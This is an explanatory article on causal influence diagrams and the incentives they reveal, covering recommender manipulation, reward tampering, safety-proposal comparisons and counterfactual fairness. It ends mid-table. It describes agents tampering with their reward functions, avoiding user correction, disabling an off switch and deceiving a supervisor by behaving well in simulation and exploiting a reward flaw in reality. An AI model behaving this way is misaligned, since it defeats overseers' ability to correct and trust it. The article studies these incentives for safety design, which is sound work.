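# Causal influence diagrams beyond incentive analysis: fairness, intent, deception and the discovery of agents

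## What is a causal influence diagram, and which incentives does it show?

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Each node is a variable, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Some nodes are decisions, which an agent makes. Others are utilities, which measure how well the agent does by its own objective. The rest are chance variables, which make up the agent's surroundings. The agent can be a person or a company, though researchers developed these diagrams mostly with machine-learning systems in mind. They use the diagrams to work out an agent's incentives, meaning which variables it would gain from knowing about and which it would gain from influencing as a means to its goal.

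Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford developed the method from 2019 onwards, and most of the work comes from the Causal Incentives Working Group around Tom Everitt and Ryan Carey. Engineers can draw the diagram before training starts and without access to the system's internals, because they choose its objective and inputs. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) concede that the predictions are imperfect and rest on the assumption that the system is capable enough to do what helps its objective. An early worry was reward tampering, where a system raises its measured reward by interfering with whatever produces the measurement. Later papers applied the same mathematics to unfair predictions, intent, deception, and the question of whether a system contains an agent at all.

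Influence diagrams are much older than CIDs. Ronald Howard published a theory of the value of information in 1966, and he and James Matheson described influence diagrams in 1984. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter connected the diagrams to causal reasoning in the 1990s, and Philip Dawid proposed a version with explicit functions in 2002. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended them to several agents, work that *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) treats as the first synthesis of causal modelling and game theory. Much of this older literature required only the arrows downstream of a decision to be causal, whereas every arrow in a CID is causal. CIDs are still used, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which formalises the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

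### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

In a causal graph, the nodes are variables and the arrows never form a loop. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) borrow a small example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose theory of causation underlies these diagrams. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, which prompts the security company to call. The arrows represent claims about what happens when someone intervenes from outside. Setting off the alarm by hand will prompt the call but won't bring a burglar. An intervention changes the variables downstream (the descendants) but does not change those upstream (the ancestors).

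The graph gives no strengths or probabilities. A structural causal model (SCM) supplies them by attaching a function to each variable. The function takes the variable's direct causes, its parents in the graph, plus a random input that belongs to that variable only, and returns a value:

X = f(parents of X, random input of X)

The random inputs are independent of one another and are the only source of chance in the model, so their values determine everything else. The probability of an event is the total probability of the combinations of input values that produce it.

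Because the randomness is in separate inputs, we can hold it fixed and work out what would have happened under different conditions. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function and all the inputs unchanged. For any other variable W, $W_x$ is the value W takes in the altered model. Since the inputs are the same, comparing $W$ with $W_x$ shows how the intervention affects W for the same person or on the same day.

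A nested counterfactual isolates the part of an effect that travels through one variable, which a single intervention can't always do. Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who could put a lecture online. Doing so would affect test results both directly and through attendance. Suppose the lecture is not online, and we want to know how the test would have gone if attendance had been what it would be for an online lecture, with nothing else changed. We first compute attendance under do(online). Then we return to the original model, where the lecture is still offline, set attendance to that value, and compute the test result. This is written $T_{A_l}$, meaning test performance T with attendance A set to the value it would have had under l, the lecture online.

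### Adding an agent

In a CID, the arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides, while the arrows into all other nodes show ordinary causal influence. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds a function for every variable except the decision. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) built the main statement of the theory on SCIMs in *Agent Incentives*. The missing function is the agent's policy, the rule by which it turns observations into a choice, which may include some randomness of its own. Once a policy is added, the SCIM becomes an SCM, and every intervention and counterfactual described above has a definite answer in it. A different policy gives a different SCM. A policy is optimal if no other gives a higher expected total of the utilities.

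A content recommender makes a convenient example, since the papers themselves use one; the numbers here are invented. The decision is whether to show a user polarising or neutral posts. The posts affect the user's opinion, which ends up extreme or moderate. Clicks are the utility, and they depend on both the opinion and the post. So there are three arrows: post → opinion, opinion → clicks, and post → clicks. (The published diagram also has the user's original opinion and the recommender's model of it, which the arithmetic can do without.)

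| Posts shown | Chance that opinion becomes extreme | Click rate, extreme user | Click rate, moderate user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarising | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The policy "always polarising" gives expected clicks of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The policy "always neutral" gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. Polarising posts are optimal, although the objective does not include opinions and moderate users prefer neutral posts.

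### Observations that an optimal policy can ignore

Influence runs only along the arrows, but information can run against them. Wet ground is evidence of rain without causing any. To tell from a graph whether one variable carries information about another, given what an observer already knows, researchers use a test called d-separation. Take any path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and look at each variable along the way:

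- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), information passes unless the observer already knows B.
- In a collider (A → B ← C), information passes only if the observer knows B or something downstream of B.

The alarm illustrates the collider rule. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, but a householder who hears the alarm and then learns of an earthquake has less reason to suspect a burglar, so knowing about the alarm makes the two dependent. If every path between two variables is blocked, the known variables d-separate them, and the two are independent given those variables in every model with that graph. If any path is open, they are dependent in at least one such model.

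Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper applies the test to a fitness tracker. A machine-learning system recommends a calorie intake, with the user's fitness as its objective. Fitness depends on the intake and on how active the user is, which the system cannot observe. It does observe a step count and an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. The step count is useful because the fork step count ← activity → fitness is open. The distance estimate is useless to a system that already has the step count, because the only path from the estimate to fitness runs through the step count, and observing the step count blocks that path.

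An observation that passes this test is requisite. An optimal policy can ignore the others, and deleting their arrows into the decision gives the minimal reduction of the graph. For the tracker, this removes the arrow from estimated distance to calorie intake but keeps the arrow from step count. On a larger graph, Shachter's 1998 "Bayes ball" algorithm can trace the paths. It marks the decision and all the observations except the variable being tested. A ball then starts at a utility that the decision can affect and rolls backwards along arrows through unmarked nodes. At any unmarked node it may turn and roll forwards, and when it rolls forwards into a marked node it bounces back. If the ball reaches the variable being tested, that variable carries useful information.

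### Four incentives and their criteria

*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses these tools to define four concepts for diagrams with a single decision. Each concept has a graphical criterion, which is a test that uses only the graph.

A variable X has **value of information** if the best expected utility the agent can reach is strictly higher when it observes X before deciding than when it does not. Howard introduced the idea in 1966. The criterion extends the one for requisite observations to variables that the agent does not observe. X must not be downstream of the decision, and an open path, given the decision and the other observations, must connect X to a utility that is downstream of the decision. Physical activity meets both conditions. The system would do better if it could observe activity directly, and in practice it may infer activity from the steps.

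A variable X has a **response incentive** if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on X changes the decision for some setting of the random inputs. The policy is fixed before the intervention, so it can't be adapted to it. Requiring this of every optimal policy excludes unnecessary responses. A policy that waters the lawn whenever the newspaper comes could be optimal if watering makes no difference on those days, but another optimal policy would ignore the newspaper. The criterion for a response incentive is a directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction. Whether a protected attribute such as race has a response incentive matters for counterfactual fairness. It also matters whether an instruction to switch off an AI system has one.

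**Value of control** goes back to Matheson and Shachter, among others. X has value of control if the agent could raise its best expected utility by choosing, along with its policy, a new rule for how X behaves. The criterion is a directed path from X to a utility in the minimal reduction. The path may pass through the decision, so the tracker's firmware qualifies. Better firmware makes the step count more accurate, which improves the advice.

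An **instrumental control incentive** (ICI) is the narrowest of the four incentives and the most relevant to concerns about manipulation. A variable X has an ICI if, under every optimal policy, the decision affects utility through X. The criterion is a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X or ends at X.

Applied to the tracker, the criteria give the following answers. A "yes" means that the graph allows the incentive.

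| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Step count | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Tracker firmware | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Estimated distance | no | no | no | no |
| Fitness | does not apply | no | yes | yes |

The firmware has value of information because of the collider rule, since knowing the firmware helps the system interpret a step count it has already seen. Value of information and value of control often go together, as they do here, but a variable can have one without the other. Dirty gym clothes, for example, have value of information because they are evidence of exercise, but they have no value of control because dirtying them some other way doesn't make anyone fitter.

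The last column is almost empty because a calorie recommender can affect only fitness in this diagram, so it has no intermediate variable to use as a means. But in the post recommender's diagram, opinion is on the path post → opinion → clicks, so the criterion allows an ICI on it.

### Why the 2019 definition had to change

The first version of the theory had no ICI. The 2019 paper instead used an "intervention incentive", which is the same as value of control. An agent has one on a variable X if it would benefit from controlling X, whether or not it can. Carey and colleagues objected that this gives agents incentives over variables they cannot influence. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to bring it about. The matching "observation incentive" had the same problem, since a pilot would have one for altitude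 even if every altitude sensor were broken beyond repair. Both concepts identify control or information that the agent lacks, and are a poor guide to what it will do.

The 2019 paper acknowledged this difficulty. If X is not downstream of any decision, and the model is literally true, the agent can no more influence X than people can influence gravity. The paper's defence was that models are seldom literally true. For example, the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, an influence that no designer would have drawn as an arrow. On that view, a value of control over something supposedly out of reach marks a place where a mistake in the diagram would have serious consequences. This is a fair point, and explains why the 2021 theory keeps value of control under its old name. But the objection still holds when value of control is used to predict behaviour,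 and the replacement concerns the influence the agent actually has.

Stating the replacement exactly requires a nested counterfactual. Let U be total utility, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else followed the decision actually made. Carey and colleagues, who then called it a "control incentive", say that X has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation the agent might face and some alternative decision d for which the expected value of $U_{X_d}$ differs from the expected value of U. Statisticians call this difference a natural indirect effect.

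*Incentives from a causal perspective*, a plain-language account by Everitt, Fox and colleagues in the working group, gives a less formal picture. The agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, X has an ICI. Giving the agent full control of X would not test for an ICI, because that measures value of control.

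In the recommender example, the optimal policy shows polarising posts and earns 0.66 expected clicks. If the posts stayed polarising but users' opinions were what they would have been under neutral posts, only 10% of users would become extreme, and expected clicks would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. Because this differs from 0.66 and the optimal policy is unique, there is an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on opinion.

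Polarising posts get more clicks than neutral ones only because they change users' opinions. With opinions held at their neutral distribution, switching from neutral to polarising posts lowers clicks from 0.54 to 0.36, so a recommender that could not change opinions would do better with neutral posts. Letting opinions shift adds 0.30, which brings clicks to 0.66, a net gain of 0.12.

### Soundness, completeness and a particular system

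A graphical criterion is sound if it never misses an incentive that could exist. The proof for the ICI is short. If the graph has no directed path from the decision through X to a utility, then it lacks a directed path from the decision to X, one from X to a utility, or both.

If there is no path from the decision to X, changing the decision cannot change X. For every setting of the random inputs, X already has the value it would have under d, so setting X to that value changes nothing and $U_{X_d}$ equals U. If there is no path from X to any utility, setting X to any value leaves utility unchanged, so $U_{X_d}$ again equals U. In both cases the two expectations agree in every situation and for every d, so there is no ICI. This argument does not depend on the functions or probabilities, or on the policy being optimal, so it holds for every SCIM with that graph.

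Conversely, a criterion is complete if every incentive it allows occurs in at least one model with that graph. Carey and colleagues prove this for the ICI by building such a model. Every variable can be 0 or 1. Along the path from the decision through X to the utility, each variable copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are set to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1. If X had instead behaved as it would under decision 0, utility would be 0. The two expected utilities differ, so X has an ICI.

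That is a much weaker assurance than soundness gives, because the author of the proof chooses the model. If the path is missing, no system that the diagram describes correctly has an ICI, but a system with the path may or may not have one. Suppose that extreme users clicked exactly as moderate ones do, at 0.3 on polarising posts and 0.5 on neutral ones. An engineer who did not know this would draw the same graph, and the criterion would still return "possible", but there would be no ICI because opinion would make no difference to clicks. To find out whether a particular recommender has an ICI, somebody has to measure the click rates.

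An ICI also does not predict the direction of the influence. Suppose we change one number in the original example, so that extreme users click on polarising posts with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9. Polarising posts now have an expected utility of 0.48, and neutral posts, at 0.54, are optimal. This recommender leaves most of its users moderate, but it still has an ICI on opinion, because neutral posts shown to users with the opinions that polarising posts produce would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The definition requires only that utility depend on the decision through opinion, so it does not distinguish an optimal policy that manipulates people from one that affects them but happens to do little harm.

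The other three criteria are also sound and complete for a single decision. For value of information, Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998) and Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001) had already shown that an observation that fails the test is useless, and Everitt and his co-authors proved the converse. All the criteria give a yes or no answer without measuring strength, so an ICI worth 0.30 clicks and one worth a millionth of a click look the same on the graph.

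Even when a sound criterion rules out an incentive, the conclusion depends on the diagram. Carey and colleagues consider rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. This removes the path from opinion to utility, and with it the ICI. But they warn about proxies, meaning variables that tend to move together. If the click predictor has absorbed the effects of changing opinions, an incentive on the prediction can produce much the same posts as an incentive on the opinion would have. A missing arrow can also make the conclusion misleading. They cite an argument by Miller, Milli and Hardt that no one can infer incentives without causal assumptions, so purely statistical methods can't replace getting the arrows right.

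The restriction to one decision is also awkward, since most systems of interest act repeatedly and among other agents. The working group describes two workarounds. An analyst can hold all decisions but one fixed, which is wrong if the other decisions would adapt. The analyst can also treat the whole policy as one large decision, but this doesn't show which decision an incentive belongs to, and it fails when there is more than one agent. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give an example from ordinary reinforcement learning, where one component, the actor, chooses actions to get high scores from another, the critic, which tries to predict the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path leads from the actor's action through the state of the world to that score. The actor therefore has no ICI on the state by the single-decision criterion, but it behaves as though it were trying to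 control the state, because the critic's scores track the rewards that the state brings.

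## What was the framework meant to do for AI safety?

Before 2019, researchers who worried about harmful incentives in AI systems often argued from philosophy or built a new mathematical model for each problem. Everitt and colleagues hoped that one method would cover many of these problems. In their 2019 paper on single decisions, they wanted the graph to show designers which information and which points of influence need extra protection. For example, a hiring classifier should not use ethnicity, and a learning agent should not take control of its own reward mechanism. Different training methods give different diagrams, so a designer could compare methods on paper, reject those with harmful incentives and look for alternatives without such incentives.

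### A system that answers questions

The 2019 paper tries this on a system whose only job is to answer questions correctly. Such a system can influence the outcomes it predicts, even though it looks safe because it affects the world only through its answers. For example, investors might ask it about a company's prospects, and it might be rewarded if its answer proves right. If people trust the system, a forecast of bankruptcy can scare off investors and cause the bankruptcy, and the system then receives its full reward. The diagram contains the path answer → state of the world → reward, so the system may have an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

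In 2017, Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle. After each question, the operators toss a biased coin. On heads, they read the answer and the reward is zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the truth and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The path from the answer through the world to the reward is broken in both cases, because heads removes the arrows into the reward and tails removes the arrow from the answer to the world.

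The scheme has limitations that the graph does not show. It works only for questions whose true answer becomes known later without anyone having acted on the system's reply. The system also must not have access to the result of the coin toss, because any answer is optimal when the reward is fixed at zero.

### Two ways to tamper with a reward

The fullest application of the method to safety is *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues released in 2019 and revised substantially before it appeared in *Synthese* in 2021. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring it as much reward as possible. They expected a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences, such as isolating or encrypting the machinery that computes the reward, so they looked for objectives under which tampering would bring the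 agent no benefit, however capable it became.

The machinery usually includes a program that computes the reward, the information fed to that program, and sometimes a way for the user to correct it. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes the program or the feedback that trains it. In a similar case from 1954, rats in an experiment could press a button to stimulate their own pleasure centres through an electrode, and they did so until they forgot to eat. An agent tampers with the input if it leaves the program alone but feeds it false information, like a self-driving car that exploits a GPS fault to appear to have arrived. The paper sets aside a third problem, in which the program rewards the wrong thing and the agent pursues that reward without interfering with anything.

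To draw the first kind of tampering, let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step t, $A_t$ the agent's action, and $\Theta_t$ the reward function then in force. The reward is

$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$

The designer wants the agent to earn reward along the path $A_1 → S_2 → R_2$ by changing the world. But if actions can alter the reward function, there is also a path $A_1 → \Theta_2 → R_2$, and the graphical criterion allows an instrumental control incentive on $\Theta_2$.

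The graph doesn't show that this influence is improper. The user's legitimate corrections also change $\Theta_2$, so the designer has to state separately which part of the environment counts as the reward function and which ways of affecting it are acceptable. If the designer had drawn the whole environment as a single state variable, the graph would not have shown the tampering path.

### Rocks and diamonds, step by step

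The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds and no rocks. Two parameters, each +1 or −1, set the reward at every step:

$R_t = \Theta_{diamond} × (diamonds in goal) + \Theta_{rock} × (rocks in goal)$

By mistake, the program starts with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. If the agent crosses the user's tile, the user corrects both values. Each value also has its own tile, and stepping on it flips that value's sign.

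Suppose the agent has time to bring in one rock and one diamond. Under the initial settings, the most it can earn is 1 per step, by bringing in only the rock. After a correction, the most it can earn is again 1, by bringing in only the diamond. But if it avoids the user and flips the diamond parameter, both objects are worth +1 and it can earn 2. A standard agent therefore tampers with the parameter and collects both objects, a result worth 1 − 1 = 0 by the user's standard.

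The first remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. At each step k, the agent predicts the future states that a plan would produce and scores them all with its current reward function, so it maximises $\sum R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. Flipping the diamond parameter no longer helps, because the agent will still score its plan with the old value. The diagram no longer has an arrow from $\Theta_2$ to the reward that the agent maximises at step 1.

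However, a longer path remains, $A_1 → \Theta_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3$, because the agent will use $\Theta_2$ to choose its action at step 2. If the agent crosses the user's tile, it will later push the rocks back out to make room for diamonds, which is a loss under its current parameters. An agent that takes this into account walks around the user, leaves the parameters alone and gathers rocks. It no longer inflates its reward, but it now has an incentive to avoid correction.

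The paper removes this path too, by having the agent plan as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions. Such an agent has no incentive to prevent or cause a change to the reward function. In the grid, it passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds, but this result depends partly on the layout. A wall blocks the way to the right and the user stands directly below the agent, so the direct route crosses the user's tile. If the user had stood in a far corner, the same agent could have gone on gathering rocks, since it has no incentive to seek correction.

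Even this result needs two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend on the state of the world and not on later versions of the reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that the first could fail because an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. For the agent that anticipates changes, the result also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might tamper with the reward function just to learn from the user's reaction.

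### Learning what the user wants

An agent might be designed to look for the right objective without being able to gain by changing it. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and the user's input as evidence about it. The agent's actions can't change this function, so the diagram has no path from the decision to it. The evidence can affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only incentive regarding the evidence is to make it more informative. In the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user's tile as soon as possible.

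This is more useful than indifference, but it creates a problem because a forceful interrogation may also be informative. The designer must specify how the user's behaviour relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and cannot learn the relation from data. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

A variant avoids that specification. The agent works out which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It then maximises that function. The agent's actual behaviour towards the user doesn't affect which function this is, so the agent can't gain by manipulating the user's corrections. But it may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Both kinds of learning can require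 a lot of computation.

### False inputs

Input tampering requires a different diagram. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward program observe only four tiles, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The harmful path runs from the action to the relation between the world and the observation, then to the observation, and then to the reward.

One solution is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then there is a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. However, according to the paper, anyone who could write such a function would usually find it easier to program the policy directly.

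Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal is more practical. It computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped a diamond to its lens can still know that there is no diamond. But in the equations for the combined design, actions can still affect observations, which can affect beliefs and, through them, the reward. Because this path remains, the graphical criterion can't establish that the solution works. The argument depends on the beliefs being accurate and on the reward program interpreting them correctly, which is difficult when the beliefs are the internal state of a neural network. An agent that anticipates changes to its predictive model may also have an incentive to preserve that model, because a new one could encode the same beliefs differently and so change the reward computed from them.

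All of this describes what optimal agents would do. Everitt and colleagues left it to later work to turn the principles into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible. Their results also don't help anyone write a good reward function.

### Comparing safety proposals

To compare training schemes, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew diagrams of the best-known proposals for making highly capable AI safe in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. One of these proposals was debate, in which two systems argue and a human judge rewards the more convincing one.

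The clearest comparison is between two ways of teaching an agent a person's preferences. In reward modelling, people give feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a model trained on that feedback supplies the reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent and a human act in the same environment for the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. In the diagrams, preferences affect the reward directly in the cooperative scheme, but only through the feedback in reward modelling. The agent's actions also affect the feedback, so under reward modelling the agent could gain by influencing what people report.

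Other proposals fitted the framework less well. Eric Drexler had argued that advanced AI may take the form of many limited services instead of one agent. A causal influence diagram can show each service as an agent, but the overall system isn't naturally described as an agent.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* left out indifference methods, which adjust an agent's objective so that it neither resists nor seeks some intervention. A researcher who wanted to add them to the comparison found them much harder to draw than expected, according to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). For example, the best available diagram of the agent with a safety layer in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) is also a perfect diagram of the baseline agent without one. The two agents differ in their functions, which a graph leaves out, so no test that uses only the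 graph can distinguish the safe design from the unsafe one.

### When someone overrides the agent

All these analyses assume that a trained agent maximises its reward. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, examined whether common learning algorithms do so when the action carried out can differ from the one the agent chose. This can happen when a supervisor interrupts a robot or the robot damages its own motors.

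How an agent responds to the possibility of being overridden depends on how its algorithm values an action. Q-learning adds the immediate reward to the value of the best action available next, whether or not the agent will be able to take it. Sarsa instead uses the value of the next action. When someone may override the agent, that can be either the action the policy would pick ("virtual" Sarsa) or the action that actually occurs ("empirical" Sarsa). Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that receive the most reward.

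Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered with the agent's actions. Empirical Sarsa, when it converges, accounts for future interference but not for interference with the present action. Only direct reward maximisation, the objective behind evolution strategies, fully accounts for both.

They tested this in three small environments. In the first, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3. In the second environment, the agent can disable its off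 switch. In the third, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random.

| Algorithm | Simulation or reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Enters reality, tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Enters reality, tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Stays in simulation and exploits | yes | no |
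| Evolution strategies | Behaves well in simulation, exploits in reality | yes | no |

The results in the first environment were the same in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which is also the most worrying of the four because it deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable, despite earning less, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. The other columns show that an algorithm that ignores interruptions has the drawback of also ignoring damage to itself. A designer can sometimes avoid this by recording the chosen action instead of the executed one, so that the algorithm treats the effect of the whisky as part of the environment.

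A correct diagram of the environment may therefore be the wrong one for incentive analysis. Langlois and Everitt had to draw the causal structure that each algorithm in effect optimises, and for Q-learning this structure lacks the arrow through which interference changes the action. Two engineers with the same environment and rewards could need different diagrams if they use different algorithms. The proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every pair of state and action and try every combination infinitely often. They don't cover large neural networks, for which it is harder to say what structure training optimises.

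### The admitted limits, applied to trained networks

The 2019 paper on single decisions states that the method requires a known diagram, and *Agent Incentives* adds that many of the diagram's arrows follow from the designer's own choices. This is true of arrows involving the objective and the inputs, but much less so of those involving users, markets and the computers on which a system runs, and tampering routes are often unplanned. Everitt and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for several possible graphs, which helps when only a few arrows are in doubt. The need for a known diagram is therefore a mild limit for a network trained in a closed simulator, but a serious one for a network that deals with the public or the internet.

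The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Christopher Meek showed in 1995 that almost all probability distributions make two variables dependent if the graph permits it, and the 2019 paper suggests that a similar result could hold for incentives. If so, nearly every incentive that a graph allows would exist at some strength, but many would be too weak for a network to learn in a finite amount of training. An engineer with a large diagram could get a long list of possible incentives with no order of priority.

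Changing causal relations are hard to draw in an influence diagram, because the arrows are fixed while an early event may determine what can affect what later. Decision trees handle this better but take up far more space. The reward-tampering paper represents the changeable relation as a variable, $\Theta_t$. This works when the designer can list in advance what might change, as in a grid with two parameter tiles. It helps little with a network that can write and run its own programs, and so create connections that nobody listed.

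The most restrictive assumption for trained networks is that the policy is optimal. The 2019 paper calls perfect rationality "almost always unrealistic" but defends it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. Everitt and colleagues' paper on safety frameworks adds that a network with frozen weights receives no reward, but may still act as if it were maximising the reward from its training. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Q-learning under interruption is a case where it does not. The reward-tampering paper also sets aside the possibility that a trained model pursues a goal other than the training objective.

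Even if a path is missing from the diagram, a trained network may affect a variable, either as a side effect or because of something it learned for another purpose.

The programme as it stood in 2021 had five defining features:

- Its question was what an optimised system will seek to influence.
- Its object was a diagram of the training setup, including the objective, and not the trained network itself.
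- Its characteristic result was a criterion that needs only the graph.
- Its use was redesign before training, usually by removing a path from the objective.
- Its assumptions were a known graph and an optimal policy.

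## What does the framework say about unfair predictions?

Work on causal influence diagrams has addressed fairness from the start. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues applied the diagrams to two cases, question-answering systems and alleged sex discrimination in university admissions. Both applications use the same kind of diagram, but safety researchers ask what a decision will influence, while fairness researchers ask what influences the decision, especially whether a sensitive attribute such as race or gender does.

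In the admissions case, the University of California, Berkeley admitted men at a higher rate than women because women had applied to more competitive departments. Judea Pearl argued that the university was not discriminating, because gender affected admission only through the choice of department. Everitt and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the university used department choice to fit the right number of students into each department. They imagine another university that wants a particular gender balance and covertly lowers the admission rate in departments that women prefer. The causal path at both universities is gender → department → admission, so a causal graph without objectives is the same for both.

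An influence diagram can distinguish the two universities because it includes the objective. Knowing an applicant's gender would help the covert university reach its goal, so gender has value of information there, but it would not help a university that only wants to fill its departments. An outsider may not know which objective a university has, but the developer of a machine-learning system knows the system's objective because they chose it.

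Other researchers developed the main alternative, which labels each causal path from the attribute to the decision as fair or unfair. Pearl defined path-specific effects in 2001, and Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Silvia Chiappa (2019) built fairness methods on them or on closely related ideas. *Agent Incentives* left a path-specific criterion to future work in 2021. Chiappa, who had commented on the 2019 paper, proposed one with Carolyn Ashurst, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt a year later.

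### When every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair

Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness in 2017. Take all the people who have attribute a and who look the same to the predictor. The policy is counterfactually fair if each possible decision would have been just as likely for them had their attribute been a′. In symbols,

$Pr(D_{a'} = d | observations, a) = Pr(D = d | observations, a)$

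for every decision d, every set of observations and every pair of attribute values. The change of attribute carries through to everything it causes. If race affects which school people attend, the comparison is with the decision they would have received after attending the other school.

*Agent Incentives* links this definition to response incentives. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to changes in it. In a model with one decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair exactly when the sensitive attribute has a response incentive.

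The proof has to deal with policies that randomise. An optimal policy that is counterfactually fair might still choose at random between equally good decisions, so a particular person's decision could change with the attribute even though the probabilities would not. But fairness guarantees that the set of decisions the policy might take is the same in the actual and the counterfactual case. If all decisions are listed in a fixed order, a new policy can always take the earliest one in that set. This new policy is still optimal, and its decision never changes when the attribute changes, so the attribute has no response incentive. Conversely, if there is no response incentive, some optimal policy ignores every change in the attribute, and that policy is counterfactually fair.

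The paper's example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects grades through the quality of the education. Gender has no effect on grades. Kusner and colleagues had shown that a decision can be counterfactually unfair towards an attribute only if that attribute is upstream of the decision. Race and gender are both upstream of the prediction, so it could be unfair towards either. The response incentive criterion first deletes observations that an optimal policy can ignore, which removes the arrow from gender to the prediction. The path race → high school → prediction remains, so the training setup creates an incentive for unfairness towards race but not gender.

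*Agent Incentives* removes the incentive by withholding the high school from the predictor. The school was the only useful input in the diagram, so the best remaining policy is to predict the same grade for everyone.

Value of information, the test used for Berkeley in 2019, gives the wrong result here. In the original diagram, race has no value of information because the school provides all the information about the grade that race could. Once the school is removed, race does have value of information, even though there is no longer an incentive for unfairness. This second result is still a useful warning, because the predictor would use another input if it turned out to correlate with race.

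### How training can add a disparity

People often blame unfair models on unfair data. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, asked when a model adds unfairness that its training labels lack. They treat the predictor as the decision, its input features as the observations and its score under the loss function as the utility. Let Y be the true label, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and A the sensitive attribute, with $a_0$ for a baseline group and $a_1$ for a marginalised one. The average total variation of a variable is the difference between the groups' averages:

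$ATV(V) = E(V | A = a_1) − E(V | A = a_0)$

Introduced total variation is the amount by which the gap in the predictions exceeds the gap in the labels:

$ITV = |ATV(\hat{Y})| − |ATV(Y)|$

In one hiring example, a model predicts from applicants' degrees whether they will pass a test. Among men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and among women the proportions are reversed. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. How much the degree affects the prediction depends on the loss function. Under squared error, the best prediction is the pass rate for the applicant's degree, so the two groups' predictions differ by only two percentage points. Zero-one loss counts only whether a prediction is right or wrong, so the best strategy is to predict that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail.

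| | Maths | Statistics | Average for men | Average for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pass rate | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 |
| Prediction under squared error | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 |
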